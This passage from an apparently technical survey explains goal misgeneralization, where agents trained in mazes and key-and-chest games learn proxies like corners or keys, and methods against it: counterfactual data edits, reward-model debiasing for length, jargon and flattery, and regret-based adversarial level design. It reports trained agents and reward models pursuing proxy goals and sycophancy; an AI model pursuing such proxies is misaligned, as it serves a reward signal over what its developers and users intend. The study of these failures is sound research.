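In the second maze game, the yellow line was in a different place in each maze, so location could not be the proxy, but the line's colour and shape never changed. When the researchers offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Random sampling alone gives that figure a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Nothing in the training levels showed whether colour or shape earned the reward, and more mazes of the same kind would not have changed this. To train the agent to seek lines,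 the designers would have needed to include red lines that gave reward or yellow gems that gave none.

The game with keys and chests shows that a proxy can persist through training without matching the concept perfectly. Only the chests gave reward, but the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce and fetching one was nearly always useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it was distracted by the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the run trying to collect those.

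The walls, keys and chests were in new places in each training level, but the proxy depended on the ratio of keys to chests. A designer looking over a sample of the levels would see plenty of variety and could easily miss that keys were always scarcer than chests.

### How many levels are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured more finely what share of separating cases is needed. They rebuilt three of these games as simple grid worlds, each with one generator for levels where the proxy and the goal agree and another for levels where they mostly conflict. Mixing the two generators let them set the share $\alpha$ of separating cases anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 for comparison.

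In the first world, the cheese is either in the top left corner or anywhere in the maze. In the second, the cheese sits on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in separating levels, and the run ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. The third world has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating levels. After training, the researchers tested every agent on both kinds of level.

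Domain randomization needed about 10% separating cases in the first and third worlds and about 1% in the second. Below those shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On separating levels they scored well by the proxy's standard and poorly by the real one, so they had learned the wrong goal and were not merely incompetent. (Methods that search for levels on which the agent does badly managed with smaller shares in most of these tests.)

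| Game | Proxy | What the proxy costs on a separating level | Share that was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | End of the level | The coin, unless it lies on the way | 2% (smaller shares not tried) |
| Cheese in the corner | Corner | Anything from a detour to the whole reward | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Dish | The whole reward, because the run ends there | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Keys | Mostly delay | About 10% |

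The 10% figure for the corner amounts to a large number of mazes. Training lasted 200 million steps, in rounds of 128 steps in each of 256 parallel mazes. If every round used fresh mazes, the agent saw roughly 1.6 million of them. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, the agent would have seen more than 15,000 such mazes, and it still ended up preferring the corner.

The dish needed a smaller share even though the researchers had made it conspicuous by entering its position in the agent's input six times and the cheese's only once. When each position was entered once, domain randomization worked somewhat even with very small shares. A cue's prominence therefore makes a large difference to the share needed, and none of these percentages is a reliable guide to another environment.

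### When a proxy is good enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why a small share is risky. Domain randomization aims to maximize average return over the training levels, but real training stops before it reaches the exact maximum. Suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance of the training. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again be the shares of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing.

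Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then some policy $\pi$ meets the training tolerance, pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return there.

The proof constructs such a policy. On each $C$-distinguishing level, let $\pi$ follow a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than $C$. On every other level, let it follow any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. If $\pi^*$ is a policy that is truly optimal on every level, the two can differ in training only on the distinguishing levels. Write $J$ for the average true return, with "dist" for the average over the distinguishing training levels alone. Then

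$$J(\pi^*;\text{train})-J(\pi;\text{train})=\alpha\,\big[J(\pi^*;\text{dist})-J(\pi;\text{dist})\big]\le\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

because the bracket cannot exceed 1. In deployment, the policy loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, so its average shortfall is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, the policy gives up at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards.

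The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the tolerance. Whether training finds it depends on what the learner tends to pick up first, which is outside the theorem's scope by design. In CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, many coin-seeking policies would also have met the tolerance, but the agents learned something else.

Having $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee safety either. The bracket in the proof's equation is the average loss on a separating level, and if that loss is small, training can fail to remove the proxy even when the share of separating levels is much larger than $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose that collecting the unnecessary keys delays every chest by 50 steps. At a discount factor of 0.999, this reduces the return on that level by about 5%, so even at $\alpha=0.1$ the average training return falls by only about half a percent.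 The loss may be larger in practice, because runs end after 128 steps and a delayed agent may miss some chests altogether. A small loss per level may be part of the reason why the keys world needed so many separating levels.

A policy can also follow the proxy in some separating levels and not in others. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, it could lose the entire reward on a tenth of the separating levels and still pass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar when they moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in a single maze and recorded how well each agent did. Agents reached the cheese on more of the squares as the share of separating levels in training rose, but some agents failed to reach it on particular squares.

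In the grid worlds, the researchers could calculate the best possible return on each level and see how far an agent fell short. Designers of a complicated environment usually don't know the best return, so they don't know $\varepsilon$ and can't check whether $\alpha$ exceeds it.

Longer training should reduce the tolerance, and the researchers tested this in the world with the dish. With 1 separating level in 1,000, agents gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With still smaller shares, the gains tailed off, and 1.5 billion steps were not enough to stop them. One would expect this pattern from the linear example, where the time needed to tell a concept from its proxy grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If one case in 1,000 takes several hundred million steps, one in 10,000 would take several billion.

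### Variety that leaves the proxy alone

More varied training is not necessarily safer, but Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) make a case for much more variety in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They argue that collecting more experience or more tasks in a fixed world leaves agents brittle, and that developers should generate large numbers of environments with different rules. To measure how different two environments are, they propose having an agent try various ways of behaving in both and comparing the resulting records of observations, actions and feedback. If no way of behaving produces a difference, the environments are the same for the agent's purposes.

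The paper's argument is plausible as a claim about capability, but its measure of diversity does not help with proxies. Two mazes with different walls produce different records, so they count as different environments, and a million mazes would count as very diverse even if the cheese were always in the corner. A suitable measure would depend on whether a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker earn different rewards.

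General variety can even make matters worse. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because without one the agent never becomes competent enough to pursue a wrong goal in new situations. An agent trained in a single maze gets lost in the next one, and it takes thousands of mazes to produce an agent that can reach the corner of a new maze when the cheese is elsewhere. Varying the walls teaches the agent to navigate, but it learns to seek the cheese rather than the corner only if the cheese's position relative to the corner also varies.

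*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes recorded separately by many groups. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another part. The paper attributes this to each group having filmed its own few tasks in its own surroundings, so that a policy can infer the task from the scene and do well in training while ignoring the instruction.

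They work out how strong such a link is in a simple case with two laboratories. Let $u$ be what should determine the robot's actions, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each laboratory the two are independent, and the laboratories have no objects or viewpoints in common. The normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

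$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{D+4}$$

where $D$ adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of $u$ and of $v$ within each laboratory. With one object and one viewpoint per laboratory, $D=0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, $D=8$ and the figure drops to a third.

The unnormalised mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the viewpoint always reveals which laboratory the recording came from. More variety inside each laboratory lowers only the normalised figure, because there is more to know about each scene. To remove that bit, the laboratories have to share viewpoints or objects. Xing and colleagues derive a bound that reaches zero when the laboratories share all their viewpoints and objects, though this must also require using them in similar proportions. If two laboratories share two objects and two cameras, but one uses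 the first of each 90% of the time and the other uses the second of each 90% of the time, guessing the object from the camera is still right 82% of the time.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, and tested them with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the reliance on viewpoint in all three types of policy they tried. Success on the swapped pairings rose from zero. The policies usually stopped relying on viewpoint before they could do the task reliably, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that a policy still relies on viewpoint.

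In another test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so each viewpoint now identified a single task. Success on the swapped pairings fell to zero.

Another experiment used a real robot arm with two cameras. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained policy, $\pi_0$, on one object filmed from the first camera and another filmed from the second. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task it had learned from that camera instead of the one in the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75%, and the robot stopped doing the wrong task. Adding artificial views of the original scenes from the other camera instead raised it to 55%. These experiments are small, and people scored the degree of shortcut learning by eye.

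Adding the third object worked even though the new data never showed either of the original objects from the other camera. A policy could have fitted every demonstration by following the instruction when it mentioned the third object and going by the camera otherwise. The network instead learned to follow the instruction in general, presumably because that rule is simpler. So cases that separate the concept from its proxy can help with objects they don't contain, but only because training happens to favor the general rule.

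Xing and colleagues conclude that nobody can vary everything at once, and they recommend holding the less important factors fixed while varying the important ones independently. This makes sense for a robot that has to choose among tasks. If the camera never moves, the robot can't use the camera's viewpoint to choose between the spoon and the can. The policy may then fail when someone does move the camera, but that is a different problem. The advice is riskier for an agent that learns a goal from reward. If the cheese is always in the same corner, the mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

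## Counterfactual data: changing one feature and keeping the rest

Designers who already suspect that the corner is a proxy for the cheese can take a maze from the training set, move only the cheese, and train on both versions, rather than rely on random variation. The two mazes are a counterfactual pair, meaning two training examples that differ in one chosen feature, each with its own correct reward or label. Counterfactual data augmentation means adding such counterparts to a training set.

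A mouse that runs to the corner of the original maze finds the cheese and earns 10 points. The same run past the same walls earns nothing in the copy, so the walls cannot explain the difference. The idea also works for text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One review complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8, which made the passage positive while keeping it about a sports movie.

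Ordinary data augmentation also adds altered copies, such as rotated pictures or paraphrased sentences, but it uses generic changes that should never affect the label and aren't chosen to break a particular link. Reweighting adds no examples and makes the rare ones count for more. If the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of mazes, counting each of those mazes 49 times gives the two kinds equal influence. If the cheese is never away from the corner, there are no such mazes to reweight, but an editor can still create some by moving the cheese.

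### Editing the concept or editing the proxy

Editing the concept changes the label, while editing the proxy leaves it the same. Taking the cheese out of the corner edits the concept. To edit the proxy, a designer could leave the cheese where it is and extend the maze beyond it, so that its square is no longer a corner but the mouse still earns 10 points there.

Designers who edit the concept don't need a list of proxies. Suppose every review has a partner with the opposite label. A rule that depends only on words the editor left alone must give both partners the same answer, so it scores exactly 50%, however complicated it is. This rules out the majority votes and products of proxies that can survive a badly chosen experimental design, as well as proxies nobody has thought of. It also speeds up learning to tell the concept from a proxy. If every case in the linear example of two cues had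 such a partner, telling the cues apart would be about 7 times slower than learning that the pair predicts reward, instead of 197 times.

An edit to the proxy removes only the proxy that the editor changed. Rewriting reviews at different lengths does nothing about genre.

The argument for editing the concept depends on the edit changing all of the concept and none of its proxies. Moving the cheese also moves any draught that comes from its direction, so the mouse can still find the cheese by following the draught. If the edit leaves part of the concept unchanged, the mouse will learn to ignore that part as if it were a proxy.

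### Reversing film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them 2,500 IMDb film reviews to edit. Each edit took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. After checking the edits, the researchers had 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. They trained several classifiers on different mixtures of original and edited reviews, including BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and a simple linear classifier based on word frequencies.

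| Training reviews | Linear, original test reviews | Linear, edited test reviews | BERT, original test reviews | BERT, edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

A linear classifier trained only on original reviews was no better than guessing on edited ones. It relied on words such as "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined set of original and edited reviews they appeared about equally often with both labels and no longer predicted the label. Training on the combined set lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than 2 percentage points compared with training on the same number of original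 reviews.

The edited test reviews are an easy test in one respect, because the same workers produced them under the same instructions as the training edits. Results on other kinds of text are more informative. BERT models trained on the pairs outperformed models trained on 3,400 original reviews by 5.1 points on Amazon product reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Across five types of classifier and these three sources, models trained on the pairs did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

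The share of edited examples also mattered. Adding the 1,707 edits to 19,000 original reviews raised the linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews from 60.9% to 76.2%, well below the 87.3% it reached with a balanced set.

Edits can also leave traces. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, and Kaushik and colleagues worried that a model might treat the two kinds differently. For example, it could treat "horror" as a sign of negative sentiment in reviews that look original and of positive sentiment in reviews that look edited. That rule would fit many of the pairs without capturing sentiment. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that the classifiers mostly learned something better than such a rule.

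### Sentence pairs, where edits helped less

Kaushik and colleagues also tried natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise describes students in a lecture hall, and the hypothesis that they are indoors follows from it. An editor changed the hypothesis to put the students on a soccer field, which contradicts the premise.

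In SNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 69% right, while always choosing the most common label gets 35%. The classifier can do this because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "no" or "never" in contradictions. To break the link between these habits and the labels, Kaushik and colleagues had workers make four edited versions of each of about 1,700 pairs. Workers changed the hypothesis once to fit each of the other two labels, and did the same with the premise. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses from the edited pairs did no better than always choosing the most common label.

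Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, asked whether training on the same edits improves performance on new text. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three datasets: the 1,700 original pairs, those pairs with their edits (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They did 20 runs with varied settings for each dataset and drew five different samples of the ordinary pairs. They then tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources.

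Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but 8,300 ordinary pairs did at least as well. Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is that the ordinary pairs were more varied, since an edited sentence mostly repeats the old one. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals alone. Earlier work suggests that editing a sentence takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, there is little reason to pay for edits.

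The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on two sets of 8,300 pairs, one that included edits and one that didn't. On pairs with edited premises, accuracy was 64.6% after training with edits and 44.6% without them. On ordinary pairs, it was 73.5% with edits and 77.8% without. So the edits weakened the shortcut, but accuracy on new text depends on many other things, and the variety of ordinary examples seems to have mattered just as much.

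Huang and colleagues also tested the models on hypotheses with the phrase "and false is not true" added. The model trained with edits did worse than both of the others, including the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. The added phrase doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so the edits had apparently strengthened the model's association between negation and contradiction.

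### Valid features that the editor leaves alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain both disappointments with a small model. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Each example has some valid features $x_r$, whose relation to the label never changes, and some proxies $x_s$, whose relation may change after training:

$$x_r\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_r,\,I),\qquad x_s\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_s,\,I)$$

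Suppose $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1. A linear classifier fit by least squares to the unedited data has weights $\mu_r/3$ on the valid features and $\mu_s/3$ on the proxies, so it relies on both equally. The ideal weights are $\mu_r/2$ on the valid features and 0 on the proxies.

A complete edit flips the label and subtracts $2y\mu_r$ from the valid features, which moves the example to the middle of the opposite class. The proxies don't change, so they appear with one label in the original and the opposite label in the copy. Their correlation with the label therefore cancels, and least squares finds the ideal weights without anyone having to name a proxy. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues studied a similar model in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* and, according to Joshi and He, also found that adding noise to the passages editors had changed hurt accuracy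 more than adding noise elsewhere, which suggests that editors find features that matter.

Now suppose the editor changes only some of the valid features. Let $a$ be the share of $\lVert\mu_r\rVert^2$ that belongs to the edited ones. The unedited ones behave just like proxies in the combined data, so they get a weight of 0 too. Joshi and He measure the damage by the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's output, in a test where the proxies have become pure noise. Worked through in full, the errors are

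$$\text{no edits: }\ \frac16,\qquad\text{incomplete edits: }\ \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

These are equal at $a=1/2$. (Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their proof omits a term linking the edited and unedited features.) Edits that cover less than half of the valid signal therefore do more harm than good. At $a=0.2$, the error is twice what it would be without edits.

The threshold also depends on what happens to the proxies after training. If they reverse instead of becoming noise, the error without edits rises from 1/6 to 7/18, and incomplete edits are worse than no edits only if they cover less than an eighth of the signal. The same incomplete edits can therefore reduce error when the proxies reverse but increase it when they become noise.

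To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words or changing a number. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type. The model trained on insertions got 79.3% of test pairs involving insertions right, but only 55.0% of those involving negation. A model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs got 69.3% of the negation pairs right. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases carried over better to other types, presumably because such edits include many kinds of change. When they held the number of examples fixed and increased the number of edit types, accuracy on MNLI rose.

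Mixing in plenty of ordinary data removes most of the risk that training on one type of edit will hurt performance on other types. In a training set of 7,000 pairs, with edits of a single type making up a tenth, the model trained on insertions did as well on negation as the one trained without edits. When tested on all types of edit together, training with edits raised the score by about 2 points.

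Edits also seem to help less when models have already learned more from pretraining. In a small comparison on MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

In Kaushik and colleagues' study, two workers who edited the same film review agreed on only about a quarter of the places they changed. This disagreement can be useful, because a large group of editors can cover many valid features even if each editor covers few. But editors, like the original writers, have habits that can become new proxies. Joshi and He found that the SNLI edits made contradictions even more common among hypotheses containing "no" or "not". On MNLI pairs where such a hypothesis was not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment, another known shortcut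 in this task.

### Imperfect edits and reweighting

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, edit the proxy. Their main example is a classifier that identifies a patient's condition from hospital notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so the classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. Their method, CATO, tries to produce the note that each of the other caregivers would have written about the same patient, with the diagnosis unchanged.

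Reweighting is the obvious alternative, because it needs no made-up notes. Each note with condition $y$ and caregiver $c$ gets the weight

$$w=\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

which makes condition and caregiver independent in the weighted data. Take 1,000 notes, two equally common conditions and two caregivers, each of whom sees "their" condition 98% of the time. The 980 typical notes get a weight of about 0.5 and the 20 exceptions a weight of 25. Half of the total weight now rests on 20 notes. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 notes are worth about 78.

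With good edits, every note contributes in every style and nothing is lost in this way. Feder and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier's error $R$ on data without the link satisfies

$$R\ \le\ \hat R_{\text{aug}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+D+\lambda$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on the edited training data, $N$ is the number of original examples and $D$ is the average distance between the generated texts and what the caregivers would have written. The remainder $\lambda$ goes to zero as the edits become exact. More data shrinks the square root but does not reduce $D$. Reweighting has no $D$ term, though it needs more data when the link is strong. It should therefore do better if the data are plentiful and the edits are poor.

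A simulation with eight caregivers supported this. The researchers spoiled the edits by moving each example only part of the way from one caregiver's style to another's. With 600 training examples and a strong link, even edits that went about 20% of the way beat reweighting. As the training set grew, accuracy with the spoiled edits stopped improving, and reweighting overtook the 20% edits. The 30% edits still beat reweighting at 1,999 examples, with 84.9% accuracy compared with a best possible 93.4%.

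In an experiment on restaurant reviews, Feder and colleagues selected training examples so that mentioning the food was strongly correlated with the rating (0.72), then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews to mention the food or leave it out. A classifier trained without the rewrites was 64% accurate. Reweighting raised accuracy to 68%, and adding the rewrites raised it to 75%. When GPT-4 instead rewrote reviews in the style of others picked at random, accuracy was 62%, below the original 64%, so extra text alone did not help. On the original reviews, without the artificial correlation, accuracy was 85% with ordinary training and 84% with the food rewrites.

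For the hospital notes, the researchers trained the classifier on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on records from elsewhere. CATO raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. In this case, it modified numerical representations of the notes instead of rewriting their text. It took the representation of an earlier note and added the change seen in a similar patient whose caregiver had switched. The researchers found similar patients by matching on medications and laboratory results. Without such records, a model imitating a caregiver who always notes high blood pressure might invent blood pressure readings as if they were part of the caregiver's style.

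The paper's own example shows how easily a change in style can remove content. GPT-4 wrote an imaginary discharge note for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, then rewrote it in the style of a terser doctor. The rewrite describes him as middle-aged and leaves out the hypertension. This is a fair edit to the proxy if the classifier is meant to detect pneumonia, but if it is meant to detect hypertension, the note's original label is now wrong.

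### Edited answers for reward models

Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model scores each answer and predicts that people prefer the first of two answers with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the first score minus the second and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If people usually chose the longer answer, the reward model may learn to reward length. This proxy then becomes part of the reward, which encourages a chatbot trained on it to give needlessly long answers.

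Flattery is a similar problem. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tested reward models on data where agreeing with the user correlated with correctness to varying degrees. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly less often than one that assigned random scores. The paper's method is meant to remove the bias from the network's internal representation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also works on the model instead of editing the data.

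*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) labels the answers in an existing preference dataset for features such as length, jargon and vagueness, then adds edited examples in which the feature counts against an answer. Further training on these examples brought reward models closer to human preferences on all five biases tested, with the largest improvements on jargon and vagueness. The number of edited examples presumably matters, because they teach the model to penalize the feature. Enough of them should cancel an existing preference for jargon, but too many could make the model penalize a technical term even where it is the right word.

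Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by using ties. Their method, Crome, first asks a language model which qualities matter for a good answer to a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These are edits to the concept. For the ties, Crome takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question, to which both are equally useless. The penalty for a tied pair is

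$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

When a language model makes an answer clearer, the answer often gets longer too, so a pair made of the original and the edit rewards length as well as clarity. The ties address this by placing both answers under an unrelated question, where neither answer should score higher and a preference for length shows up as an error. A reward model could still satisfy both kinds of pair by ignoring length for irrelevant answers and rewarding it for relevant ones. The method therefore relies on training to favour the simpler rule, as with the robot that learned to follow instructions from a third object.

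With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and reward models that compare two answers directly, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of Crome's advantage came from questions about safety and reasoning. On a second benchmark, which rewords or clutters the text without changing its meaning, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Every version that included ties did better than the one that used only edits to the concept.

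The improvement in robustness is smaller than it appears from those figures. Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% from the first benchmark to the second, and RRM's fell by 21.5%, so most of the fragility remained. In the version that scores each answer separately, Crome got 65.8% on the hardest chat questions, below RRM's 69.2%.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers. When each model chose from 32 candidates, Crome's choice won 44.8% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, the ordinary reward model's won 21.9%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4's judgments may partly reflect style, but Crome also picked better answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where style shouldn't matter.

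### What the editor has to know

Designers can edit a proxy only if they know about it, which largely supports the objection that anyone who knows which features matter hardly needs the method. CATO could remove the caregiver's style because its designers knew about it and had a record of who wrote each note. Editing the concept instead requires knowledge of the concept, which designers are more likely to have. Srivastava and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of Crome, that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of proxies, and nobody has to name those proxies. But the proof assumes perfect edits and proxies that don't change when the concept does, and they include ties because real edits break the second assumption.

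Automatic editing is close to perfect in a simulator, where a program can change the coordinates of the cheese without moving anything else, and the reward function supplies the new reward. Text has no coordinate for sentiment or accuracy. A language model can produce thousands of edits cheaply, but if it tends to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, its "more accurate" versions will probably sound more confident too, and the reward model will learn the same mistake. Crome still worked with a weaker editor, though its RewardBench score fell from 87.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 85.1% with Gemma-3-27B.

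Human editors produced too little variety, and automation can help with this. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and looser changes to film reviews than human editors had been allowed to make. In some settings, the resulting data improved sentiment classifiers more than the human edits did. However, looser edits may change more than one feature at once, which loses some of the control that defines a counterfactual pair.

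*SWAY* (2026) uses counterfactuals in the prompt instead of the training data. The prompt includes ten worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had presupposed the opposite. This reduced sycophancy significantly, but it didn't change the model's weights, so the model is presumably still sycophantic without the prompt.

Joshi and He suggest having a language model generate varied edits, by blanking out different parts of a text and filling them in, and having people label the results. The labellers only have to recognise whether the concept is still present after each edit, so they don't need to know in advance which features matter.

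## Letting an adversary choose the training situations

An adversary is an algorithm that searches for levels where the current policy earns much less reward than it could, so that the policy can train on them. Unlike a person editing training examples, it doesn't need to know the concept or a possible proxy. For example, a mouse that navigates well but always heads for the corner falls furthest short in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. The search should therefore find levels that separate the cheese from the corner, even if nobody suspected that the corner was a proxy.

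### Regret

The amount by which a policy falls short on a level is its regret there. If $J_R(\pi,\theta)$ is again the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, then

$$G_R(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}J_R(\pi',\theta)-J_R(\pi,\theta)$$

For a mixture of levels $\Lambda$, the regret $G_R(\pi,\Lambda)$ is the average regret over the mixture. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy has regret greater than $C$ on it. The proxy reward doesn't appear in the formula for regret, so nobody has to write it down or even think of it.

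High regret can come from either a wrong goal or incompetence. A mouse that gets lost in long corridors has high regret in any maze that has them, so early in training an adversary will probably pick those mazes. Once the mouse can find its way, the adversary can more easily identify levels that separate the intended goal from its proxies.

The adversary picks the mixture with the highest regret, and the learner tries to make even that regret small. Together they pursue an objective called minimax expected regret:

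$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G_R(\pi,\Lambda)$$

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used it to generate training levels and compared it with two older rules. One of these, which corresponds to domain randomization, treats every level as equally likely and maximizes the average score. In one of the paper's examples, this rule favours policies that average 80 but each fail on some level over a policy that succeeds on every level and scores 75. Similarly, a corner-seeking mouse can get the best average score if the cheese is rarely outside the corner.

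The other rule, maximin, ranks policies by their lowest return. Suppose one policy earns 0 in both of two environments and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the first policy, because its lowest return is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret selects the second policy, because it is never more than 1 short of the best available return, while the first policy falls 100 short in the first environment.

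### The maze with no way to the cheese

An adversary that only minimizes the mouse's return follows the maximin rule, which goes wrong when some mazes are unsolvable. Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner and stays there, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Maze | Best possible return | Corner-seeker's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 10 steps away | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
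| Cheese elsewhere, 10 steps away | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second maze can correct the mouse. An adversary that minimizes return has no reason to prefer it to the third maze, and does strictly better with the third once the mouse starts finding displaced cheese. No policy earns anything in the third maze, so the mouse learns nothing from training there. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the second maze and moves on when the mouse has learned to solve it.

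Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried return-minimizing adversaries in the corner maze. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels these adversaries selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the random mazes with cheese in the corner. Agents trained on these levels did badly even on ordinary ones. Dennis and colleagues saw a similar failure when a return-minimizing adversary could push the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They limited the adversary's strength at first, and when they lifted the limit, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

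### Building, collecting and editing levels

Dennis and colleagues call the general task unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm keeps choosing their values to suit the current policy. Regret is hard to calculate because it depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown.

Their algorithm, PAIRED, gets around this by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the one the developers want, the protagonist. A third network, the adversary, builds a maze one object at a time, placing the agent's starting square, then the goal, then the walls. Both agents play the maze several times. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. It rewards the adversary and the antagonist with this number and the protagonist with its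 negative, updates all three, and starts again with a new maze.

If the maze is unsolvable, both agents earn nothing and the adversary gets no reward. When quicker solutions earn more, the antagonist does best in simple mazes, so the adversary earns the most by building the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. The adversary therefore has a reason to start with easy mazes, and it has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

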